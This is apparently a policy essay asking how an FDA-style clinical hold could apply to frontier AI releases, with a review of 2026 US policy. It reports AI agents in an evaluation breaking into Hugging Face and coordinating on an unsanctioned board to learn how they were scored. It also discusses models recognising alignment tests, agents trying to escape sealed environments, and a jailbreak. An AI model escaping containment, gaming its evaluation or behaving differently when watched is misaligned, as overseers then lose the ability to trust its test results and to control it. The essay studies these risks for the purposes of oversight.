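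After the trial, a British expert group led by Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations, according to the BMJ's *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. They included dosing volunteers one after another and taking outside advice on higher-risk drugs, according to PharmaTimes's *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes how the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, issued a guideline in 2007 as a direct result of the trial and revised it after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016.

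Under the European Medicines Agency's revised *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), one person in each group normally gets the drug first, and the investigators review the results before dosing the rest. The protocol must set in advance the maximum exposure, the largest permitted step between doses and the rules for stopping.

Deaths in phase 1 trials seem to be rare. *EUFEMED London Conference 2017* (Van Bortel, Sourgens and colleagues, 2018) summarises a talk whose speaker counted 12 reported deaths worldwide in 50 years, five of them possibly caused by the drug. The speaker put the risk at 1 in 500,000 participants, which implies about 2.5 million participants. The count leaves out unreported deaths and probably most trials in cancer patients, but the risk would still be low even if it were ten times higher.

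Stopping a trial does not always stop the harm. Attarwala also describes the trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug. One patient's liver began to fail in the 13th week, and the investigators took everyone off the drug. Seven more patients still developed severe liver damage, of whom five died and two survived only with transplants. TGN1412 was easier to contain partly because it made people ill within about an hour.

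### Exposure, consent and recall in an AI release

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If a company of that size makes a new model its default, the model can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. A serious harm to one in a million of those 1.2 billion users would affect about 1,200 people. A phase 1 trial would almost certainly miss such a rare effect, but larger trials follow before a company can sell the drug, whereas an AI company can go from a small test to a full public release in a week.

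Consent is also much weaker in a mass AI release. Chatbot users accept terms of service, while trial participants hear a doctor explain that the drug is experimental. Participants also usually carry most of the risk in a drug trial, whereas many of the people an AI model puts at risk never use it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients have not agreed to that risk. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large technology companies, points out that employers, police and banks often use AI on people with less power, who may not know about it.

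Some releases are also permanent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and modify them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Doctors cannot remove a gene therapy either, but its permanent effects fall mainly on patients who agreed to have it.

On this view, general release is closer to selling a drug than to testing one, so it should need an agency's positive approval. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Geoffrey Hinton argued that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a drug, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least as much.

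### Withdrawal, staged release and mild harms

The strongest models run on their developers' own servers, so a developer can withdraw one from everyone within minutes, while a drug company recalling pills has to find them first. Fast withdrawal limits harms that build up with use, such as bad medical advice. It helps little with harms that happen once, because withdrawing a model does not return stolen data or erase instructions that someone has already copied. The developer also has to notice the harm before it can act. Trial staff examine each participant on a schedule, but an AI company mostly sees what people type and has to guess what happened afterwards.

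In a staged release, a developer can imitate the phases of drug testing by opening a model to a few users and adding more as results come in. This limits the damage from common faults but does less about rare ones. Suppose 10,000 people use a model and none is seriously harmed. At 95% confidence, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 360,000 people among 1.2 billion. The early users also need to resemble the later ones, because a company that starts with trusted customers will learn little about what criminals would do with the model.

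Many AI harms are mild. A wrong date or clumsy code does not justify a month's delay, just as the FDA does not require an IND for a low-risk study of a drug already on sale. This supports reviewing only the most capable models, where the worry is a rare and severe harm. It does not show that a regulator's silence is enough to justify releasing those models.

### Harm before release

An AI model can be dangerous before the public gets it, which the objection so far does not account for. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

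OpenAI had not released anything, so a wait before release could not have prevented the break-in. Hugging Face had not consented to any risk. Tests in cells and animals seldom endanger anyone outside the laboratory, so the FDA can safely exempt them, but this incident suggests that the same exemption would be too generous for AI agents.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note that a failed drug can sit on a shelf without much risk to anyone, whereas outsiders might steal an unreleased AI model or develop a similar one. They ask whether a regulator should therefore have to approve some earlier steps, such as large training runs or the operation of large data centres. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of drug regulation at the FDA.

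Another early step is using a new model to help build the next one. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is generally cautious about new regulation but considers it fairly practical, at least in principle, to require labs to evaluate internal models before using them this way. A ban on self-improving AI seems less workable to Lorica because nobody has defined what it would prohibit. The evaluation requirement is also incomplete, since someone would still have to set the criteria and decide whether a model is safe enough.

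### Toxicity data and capability tests

Drug reviewers have measurements that AI reviewers lack. For example, doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades. They can detect it with a blood test, count how often it occurs at each dose and estimate how many patients will need a transplant. Everyone in the trial takes the same molecule, so their results can be combined.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI mostly lacks these conditions. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong, let alone estimate how likely each problem is. A customer can also change how a model behaves by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and it is often unclear whether test results for one version apply to another.

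AI developers rely heavily on capability tests, which measure what a model can do, such as find security flaws. They also use red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Red-teaming tends to find problems the testers have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not allow for a large enough fall in house prices. Capability scores can also mislead if the test questions were in the model's training data.

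An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a rat's liver works the same whether or not the rat is in a study. Carpenter and Ezell mentioned this concern in 2024. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

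If a model recognises that it is being tested, this does not prove that it would behave worse outside a test, but it makes a good result less reassuring. Suppose a model avoids some dangerous behaviour in all of 1,000 tests. If the tests represent real use, the behaviour probably occurs less than 0.3 percent of the time. But if the model recognised 960 of them as tests and reviewers disregard those, reviewers can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 7 percent, based on the remaining 40.

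Tests can still catch serious problems. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in autumn 2026 after testing raised concerns about whether it obeyed users and stayed within its permissions, according to IT之家. Drug evidence can also fail. TGN1412 looked safe in monkeys, but a trial in only six volunteers exposed the mistake within hours. Researchers are trying to improve AI evidence by studying models' internal workings and testing them in more realistic settings. Even so, the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) described frontier AI as exposing the limits of today's testing.

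### Whether approval would work better

If general release of an AI model resembles the sale of a drug, the obvious answer is to require approval first. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing whose results a regulator uses to decide whether a company may go ahead. A company that cannot sell without the results has a strong reason to test carefully. The IND also fits this definition, because FDA can stop a trial after seeing the animal data. Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about approval regulation for AI therefore apply to permission to start a trial as well as permission to sell.

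They see two main obstacles. The first is enforcement. A regulator might never learn of a model, might see only some of its tests, or might approve a model that someone later modifies. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need a lot of computing power, but a strict country could still lose development to a lax one. Even the FDA has trouble making companies keep their promises. One study found that within about five years, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies on drugs approved in 2008.

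The second obstacle, which Carpenter and Ezell consider perhaps the more important, is that there are no established indicators of catastrophic AI risk. Without them, an agency would have little basis for approving or refusing a model.

They do not conclude that approval is impossible. When federal drug regulation began in 1906, the government had no power to block most drugs before they were sold, and the system took most of a century to reach its present form. AI regulators could likewise learn from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting. They acknowledge that with this gradual approach, the worst harms might come before regulators have learned enough to prevent them.

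The AI Now Institute was more positive about approval after it brought together specialists on the FDA and AI. It concluded that approval before sale is potentially the most powerful point of control, because that is when a company has most reason to cooperate. But it thought the FDA's methods translate best to particular applications, where testers can check whether a product works for its purpose. It suggested that financial regulation, which focuses on risks that spread through a whole system, might be a better guide for the general models underlying those applications. It also warned that an "FDA for AI" could become box-ticking or come under industry influence.

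AI Now also wants regulators to weigh benefits as well as harms, as FDA does when it decides whether a drug may go on sale. This is difficult for a general-purpose model because its developer rarely makes a specific, testable claim. The IND is easier to copy than marketing approval in this respect, because an AI agency that only gave permission to test would not have to decide what a chatbot is for. It would still have to assess the risk, and if it treated every uncertainty as missing information, it could put almost every frontier model on hold.

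The debate has since become more political. The executive order of June 2026 made vetting voluntary, and an article in Just Security concluded that the order "slams the door" on an FDA for AI. The article also argued that the order creates a government benchmark for when a model becomes dangerous in cybersecurity, which a mandatory system would need. Its author works for Mike Posner, who had proposed mandatory review.

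The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) predicted that an AI agency would probably "punish politically disfavored companies", particularly because AI produces speech. This is a serious concern about any licensing power, but it is probably a stronger argument against requiring approval, which officials can withhold by doing nothing, than against a hold, which they must impose by a deadline and explain in writing.

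### Where the IND model fits

The stages of an AI model's development and release differ in the same features that make a small drug trial tolerable:

| Stage | Who could be harmed | Have they agreed? | Can the developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in a sealed computer system | Few people, unless the model gets out | Not usually an issue | Yes |
| Internal use with access to live systems | Staff and outsiders whose systems it can reach | Staff perhaps, outsiders no | Yes, if it notices in time |
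| Preview for selected customers | Customers and the people they deal with | Customers only | Yes |
| General release on the developer's servers | Anyone | Mostly not | Yes, but perhaps after wide harm |
| Published weights | Anyone | Mostly not | No |

A regulator's silence is a poor basis for publishing a model's weights, because a mistake can't be undone. General release on a developer's servers is less extreme, but it is still closer to selling a drug than to running a small trial, particularly if the company skips a limited preview. Tests in a sealed environment resemble animal studies as long as the environment stays sealed.

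The IND approach fits best at two points before a mass release. One is when a developer first gives a new model access to live systems, including when it uses the model to help build a successor. The other is when the developer previews the model to a limited number of informed customers, whom it can monitor and cut off if something goes wrong.

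## What a hold on AI releases could borrow

No federal law authorizes an agency to issue a release hold, an order that delays or limits the release of an AI model. In June 2026 the government nevertheless used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI restricted a third model because officials asked it to. A law modelled on the clinical hold would therefore partly serve to regulate a power that officials already use.

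### Where policy stands in December 2026

In May, Kevin Hassett suggested that AI models be proven safe like FDA drugs, but this did not become policy. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, includes a clause that rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. In July, Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, repeated that there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

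The order instead sets up a voluntary review. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cybersecurity, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The order does not let the government extend that period, and it gives developers no rights they could enforce in court.

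The length of the review was negotiated. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes a White House spokeswoman calling the result a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. The match with FDA's thirty days is fairly superficial, because an IND sponsor must wait at least thirty days unless FDA clears the trial early, while the order gives the government no more than thirty.

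The agencies finished the detailed framework in early August, but the administration did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its terms from press reports and a source familiar with a White House briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks, though nobody has defined either condition. Developers should submit versions as close to launch as possible, and officials from several agencies review them. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could still not tell which models the framework covers or who has seen it.

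The Commerce Department has a separate arrangement. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. (The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

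The newest commitments are voluntary too. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September, and in early December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

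Proposals for binding law differ over whether anyone could stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails testing, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the transparency laws the company had supported were no longer enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, but used the Federal Aviation Administration as his model for a regulator.

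In November, Amodei added a more specific idea in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, even if no customer ever sees the stronger model.

### Three models held back in June

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic found this ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

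According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, another company found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. The order on the model came from that report rather than from a systematic evaluation.

On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners. It had planned an open launch but said it changed the plan at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argued that OpenAI had surely noticed what had just happened to Anthropic, so its consent was voluntary only in name. The Cato Institute, which seldom agrees with the Center on regulation, also saw the arrangement as a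 disguised licensing system.

Strictly speaking, neither case was a delay under the order, since the framework did not exist until August. Outsiders would have trouble seeing later delays because the framework is secret.

These interventions lasted 18 days for the Anthropic models and 12 for GPT-5.6, which is short by the FDA's standards. With a formal hold, the companies and the public would have learned what the problem was and what would resolve it, though the process would not necessarily have been quicker.

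### Who files, and what goes in the file

Almost any test of an unapproved drug in people needs an IND, so sponsors seldom doubt whether they are covered. A rule covering every new AI model would swamp reviewers, so a release hold would need a threshold. The order's threshold is based only on cyber capability, so it could miss a model whose main danger is helping someone make a pathogen. Sexton would define covered models by the amount of training as well as by capability. The Cato Institute objects to decisions based on "perceived capacity or computing power" and wants them tied to specific risks. Both could be satisfied if computing power determined only who has to file and could never justify a hold.

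Developers should also be able to find out what the threshold for review is. Officials can reasonably keep the test questions secret, since developers could train models on them, but they have less reason to hide which kinds of model need review. The order lets a developer ask whether its model is covered but sets no deadline for the answer.

The main dispute is whether filing should be compulsory. Sexton argues that a developer can leave a voluntary system whenever it likes, and that nobody would accept this for medicines or nuclear power. The Cato Institute worries that industry would capture the agency or that politicians would misuse it, but these worries are mostly about what officials may do once they have the file. A law could require developers to file and still give the agency only a narrow power to object.

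Developers should file at the two points where the IND model fits best, before first access to live systems and before a limited customer preview. The order's review comes before release to trusted partners, so it covers the second point but mostly misses the first. According to Nolan, the framework would keep the model in a high-security environment during the review and limit the access of the company's own employees. That might help a little, but staff have probably been using a launch-ready model for weeks by then.

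Much of the IND's content would carry over to AI. The developer would sign its own conclusion that the preview is reasonably safe and name the people who reached it. It would describe its security, the customers in the preview and how it would cut off access. It would also give full results for each test that supports the conclusion, because an average score can hide one disastrous run, just as the average in an animal study can hide one very sick animal. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) raises a similar concern, that people should not have to take AI's high-stakes outputs on faith. The agency should not ask for every transcript, though, because reviewers could not read them all in thirty days.

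### The clock and the meaning of silence

Nobody has shown that thirty days is the right length for an AI review. The figures of 14, 30 and 90 days came from lobbying over the order, and Amodei's 60 to 90 days is one executive's judgement. The FDA kept its thirty-day wait because reviewers had been able to do their work in that time. An AI agency could collect similar evidence by recording, for each voluntary review, the day reviewers made their last important finding. If they rarely found anything important after day twenty, a 90-day wait before a preview would be hard to defend.

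The wait should perhaps be longer before a model helps build its successor, because a flaw could carry over into the next model and no customers would be there to notice it.

Sexton, who favours mandatory review, concedes that agencies such as FDA can take years to act, citing a sunscreen ingredient that needed permission to go on sale. A trial under an IND, by contrast, can start if FDA does not object. That default is worth copying for a limited preview, since a slow agency could not block a model by doing nothing, but it does not suit general release or published weights.

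The default needs one change. The FDA can finish some written reviews after a trial is allowed to begin, but an AI agency should have to record by day thirty which tests its reviewers examined. Otherwise a developer could claim that the government had checked a file nobody had opened.

### Grounds for a release hold

The clearest proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, covers emergencies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Under the bill, the government would license private auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. This resembles the FDA's power to stop a running trial. The bill has no equivalent of the thirty-day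 wait, and Sexton complains that it never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

A law with a wait would need a list of grounds that apply from the start. Most of FDA's phase 1 list could be adapted:

- The release would create an unreasonable and significant risk of serious harm, to outsiders as well as users.
- The developer lacks the staff or security to monitor the model and shut it off. This would replace FDA's ground about unqualified investigators.
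- The safety information that the developer gives customers is misleading or materially incomplete.
- The file lacks information needed to assess the risks.

An AI release law should leave out the FDA's power to stop some studies in the public interest, because almost any objection would fit that ground. It should also leave out the power to hold later-phase trials for poor design, since a government doesn't need to decide whether a chatbot works well. The law should also forbid holds over the opinions a model expresses. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release.

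Missing information is the hardest ground for a hold to get right. If a reviewer could not hold a release on that ground, a developer would do best by testing as little as possible. But there is no settled set of AI safety tests, so a reviewer could always ask for one more. One solution is for the agency to publish the kinds of test it expects. A hold could then cite only a missing item from that list, or a named risk that the developer could investigate with an existing method. For example, a reviewer could ask how often the model's agents try to leave a sealed environment, but could not ask for proof that the model will never deceive anyone.

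The drawback is that when a danger has no test yet, the agency could stop a release only by arguing that the risk was unreasonable on the evidence it had. People who think unknown dangers are the main problem with advanced AI will find this too weak, and would do better to argue for a licence, which makes the developer prove safety. A hold is a compromise for people who think reviewers can usually say what worries them.

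### Written reasons and a deadline for answers

Written reasons are probably the easiest part of FDA's system to defend, because critics of AI vetting want them too. The Cato Institute calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed but argues that informal AI vetting is worse, because FDA at least has an established process and must decide on technical grounds. In the Anthropic case, Cato writes, the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. According to Sexton, the administration also did not explain why it lifted the controls.

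The FDA's thirty-day limit for sending the full hold letter would be too long for AI, because a developer might have a new version of the model by then. Five working days should be enough, because the agency ought to know its reasons when it imposes the hold.

FDA's deadline for answering a complete response is worth copying, but the rule that keeps a trial stopped when FDA is late needs more thought. A drug is usually still worth testing after a late reply, while an AI model loses much of its value in a few months, so an official could hurt a company by not replying. Releasing the model automatically at the deadline would also be dangerous, because the unread response might contain alarming results. A reasonable compromise would let the head of the agency extend the hold once, in writing and for a fixed period, after which the agency would need a court's agreement to continue it.

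The Constitution may also require quick access to a court, because judges could treat some AI models or their outputs as speech protected by the First Amendment. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed officials to review films in advance only if the delay was brief and a court could decide promptly, with the burden of proof on the censor. Courts have not settled how far this applies to AI. Either way, ordinary litigation would be too slow. Vanda, for example, was still on partial hold after about a year in court.

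### Partial holds

Partial holds may be the most useful thing to borrow. A developer can switch off one feature of a model or limit the number of users far more easily than a drug company can change a pill. The agency could let customers use a model for writing and coding but bar its agents from the open internet. It could also cap the number of customers, or require the developer to send risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 came back with something like this last restriction, which is roughly equivalent to a dose cap. Its new safeguards switch users to less capable models more often, according to the Cato Institute.

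The Fable 5 export controls also show how a partial hold can go wrong. They let Americans keep using the model, but the developer could not sort its users by nationality, so the controls worked as a full hold. Before a partial hold takes effect, an agency should therefore ask whether the developer can enforce the restriction. FDA's rule that reviewers should normally attempt a discussion before imposing a hold would serve this purpose.

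GPT-5.6's limited preview worked better. Some customers got the model immediately, OpenAI kept learning from their use, and the public waited 12 days. It would have been a decent partial hold, but no one published the reason for it.

### A filing followed to day 105

Suppose an invented developer wants to give 100 business customers a preview of a new model, which can work for hours as an agent with internet access. The review in this example follows the FDA's timetable, except that written reasons come faster.

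- **Day 0:** The developer files. The agency confirms the date in writing.
- **Day 12:** Reviewers send an information request. The developer ran its tests for escape from a sealed environment on an earlier version, and the model recognised most of those tests as tests. The clock keeps running.
- **Day 30:** The developer has rerun the tests on the final version but still cannot show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. The agency imposes a partial hold on the missing-information ground. The preview may start, but the agents must stay off the internet. The full written reasons arrive within a week.
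- **Day 75:** The developer sends a complete response, with results from more realistic tests, records of how the agents behaved in the preview, and a monitoring system that can cut an agent off.
- **By day 89:** The agency tells the developer whether the response is complete. If it is, the thirty days count from day 75.
- **By day 105:** The agency lifts the hold, narrows it or keeps it, and gives reasons.

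The agency has used 60 of the 105 days and the developer 45. The hold lasts 75 days, less than the 111-day median for the new INDs that came off hold within a year in fiscal 2013. If the agency finds on day 89 that something is missing and the developer needs a week to supply it, the last deadline moves to day 126.

The partial hold lets customers use most of the product from day 30, and that use helps answer the agency's question. Under a full hold they would have nothing until day 105, and the developer could offer only laboratory tests.

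A hold this long might still fail because by day 75 the developer may have a better model and no interest in defending the old one, which seldom happens with drugs. The developer could abandon its response and file for the successor, which would probably have the same problem. The agency should be able to carry its unanswered questions over to the new file, and the developer should be able to reuse its answers.

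### Which updates should need a new filing

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, a November note by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, about one every 12 days, the company would release two or three more models during a thirty-day wait, and eight or nine more during the 105 days in the example.

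If every release needed its own filing, the agency would have two or three files open from this company at any time. If all six companies in the White House accord released models as often, it would have about 15. Reviewers would either skim them or look for excuses to hold some. Peter Marks more or less admitted that this was happening at CBER when it was short of staff.

The FDA avoids this problem by generally applying the wait only once per IND. AI regulators should not copy that rule unchanged, because it would let a developer file for a modest model and then release a far stronger one under the same filing.

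It makes more sense to ask whether an update adds risk that nobody has reviewed. A developer should have to file again, and wait again, in these cases:

- The new version scores well above the last reviewed version on tests of dangerous abilities.
- The developer gives the model a new kind of access, such as control of live systems or permission to act without a person's approval.
- The developer removes or weakens a safeguard that an earlier review relied on.
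- The release becomes much wider or harder to reverse, as when a developer publishes weights.

A cheaper or faster version that scores no higher on those tests could be released with a notice and the test results. Style changes and ordinary bug fixes would need only a record. The developer should also be able to fix a security flaw immediately and report it afterwards, as the FDA lets trial sponsors do to remove an immediate hazard.

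An update has to be compared with the last *reviewed* version. Otherwise a developer could split a large increase in ability into ten small ones, each exempt. The rule's reliance on scores is a harder weakness to fix. A model that recognises tests may score lower than it could, and new software around an unchanged model can make it more capable without changing its scores. The agency would need to run some surprise checks on exempt updates and keep the power to impose a hold on a model already in use.

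### Secrecy and early meetings

The FDA keeps its files secret but publishes its rules, whereas the White House has kept the rules of its AI framework secret as well. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released the framework. That month, advocacy groups urged the President to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). According to Nolan, some smaller developers who publish their weights do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to, and fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models.

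Developers need some of FDA's confidentiality, because a review file would describe unreleased products and might describe how to get around a model's safeguards. The order already provides for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property. But AI holds should be more public than FDA's. In a drug trial, the investigators tell participants, who are the people most at risk, about a hold, whereas the people most at risk from an AI model may be strangers whose computers it can attack. If the agency restricts a model that people already use, it should immediately publish a short notice with the model's name and the general reason. For an unreleased model, it could wait until the developer releases or abandons it.

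Early meetings are already happening, in effect, under the CAISI agreements. They are worth keeping because a developer can change its tests or safeguards more easily a few months before launch than a week before. The framework's reported preference for near-final versions is sensible for the filing itself, since results from an early version may not apply to the final one, but it should not extend to advice. FDA's practice of discussing plans first and reviewing the finished evidence later suits AI well. The agency should publish the general advice that comes out of these meetings, so that it is not available only to companies with regular access to officials.

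### Who would do the reviewing

CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small to assess models systematically. The memo recommends that Congress provide at least $100 million a year, and the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, supports the same figure. More money alone may not be enough to hire reviewers who understand the newest models, because the companies that build those models can pay them far more. CBER had the same trouble hiring gene therapy specialists.

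A mandatory thirty-day clock would be risky without enough staff to review the filings. If reviewers fell behind, models would be released by default with their filings unread. If reviewers avoided this by issuing holds for missing information, the agency would become the bottleneck that its critics expect. Congress could phase the system in, starting with a duty to file and a power to hold releases only in emergencies, and add the thirty-day wait once the agency had shown that it could review filings in time.

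IVOs could supply some of the expertise. As private firms, they could hire more freely than a government agency, and Sexton notes that they might insulate decisions from the White House. But they would find it harder to get classified information, and the developers would pay them. FDA's expedited IND pilot raises the same conflict of interest, and a hold on AI releases could sensibly copy its solution, in which the outside institution only advises and the agency decides. The auditors that the six companies are now hiring could provide early evidence on whether paid reviewers report bad news, if their findings ever become public.

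### Political misuse

The strongest objection to a release hold is that a government could use it against companies it dislikes. Critics see this as a real risk because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a defence contract when it imposed the export controls. Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but met a very different response. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming one party's national committee, but not the other's, as a trusted partner before an election. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

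Among these critics, the Cato Institute wants Congress to set clear limits that apply only to significant risks. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Disclosure and fast judicial review seem more useful than an override, because Congress would rarely act before a 75-day hold had ended.

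The FDA also protects the independence of its holds by leaving them to division directors. The AI order instead has the NSA director decide which models are covered, in consultation with White House officials. Trahan has argued that the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Even a civilian agency may not be independent enough. In November PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that CAISI's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office.

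A statute could name a career official as the decision maker and require the agency to log any contact about a pending file from the White House or a competitor. A competitor's tip can be useful, as the Fable 5 jailbreak may have been, but the agency should have to test it and check whether rival models have the same flaw. The agency could also publish each company's annual number of filings and holds. These measures would leave a written record that a judge, a journalist or the next Congress could check, but they would not stop a determined president, who can still remove the head of the agency.

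### Release abroad

An IND covers trials in the United States, so a sponsor can avoid it by running the trial in Melbourne. The same rule would not work for AI, because a developer could launch in London and Americans would reach the model over the internet the same day. A release hold should therefore cover a launch anywhere by a company that builds or runs its models in the United States. Some developers might move, but a company with large American data centres, staff and customers would find moving much harder than running one trial overseas.

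Foreign developers are a bigger problem. Nolan points out that the models Washington worries about most are open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and the framework apparently leaves those models out. Critics can reasonably ask why the government should delay the American companies that cooperate while their rivals publish freely.

The harm from a delay depends on how long it is compared with the American lead. If a rival is four months behind, a thirty-day wait could use up a quarter of that lead, and a full hold of 105 days would use up most of it. Less time is lost if the developer files while it is still preparing the launch. This is another reason to prefer short review periods and partial holds, and to reserve full holds for dangers worse than losing the lead.

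A hold has no effect on a model whose weights a foreign company has already published. The government could forbid American cloud companies to host the model, which would keep it from most businesses but not from criminals. Beyond that, the government can only help likely targets prepare for attacks. The June order does some of this by offering security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.
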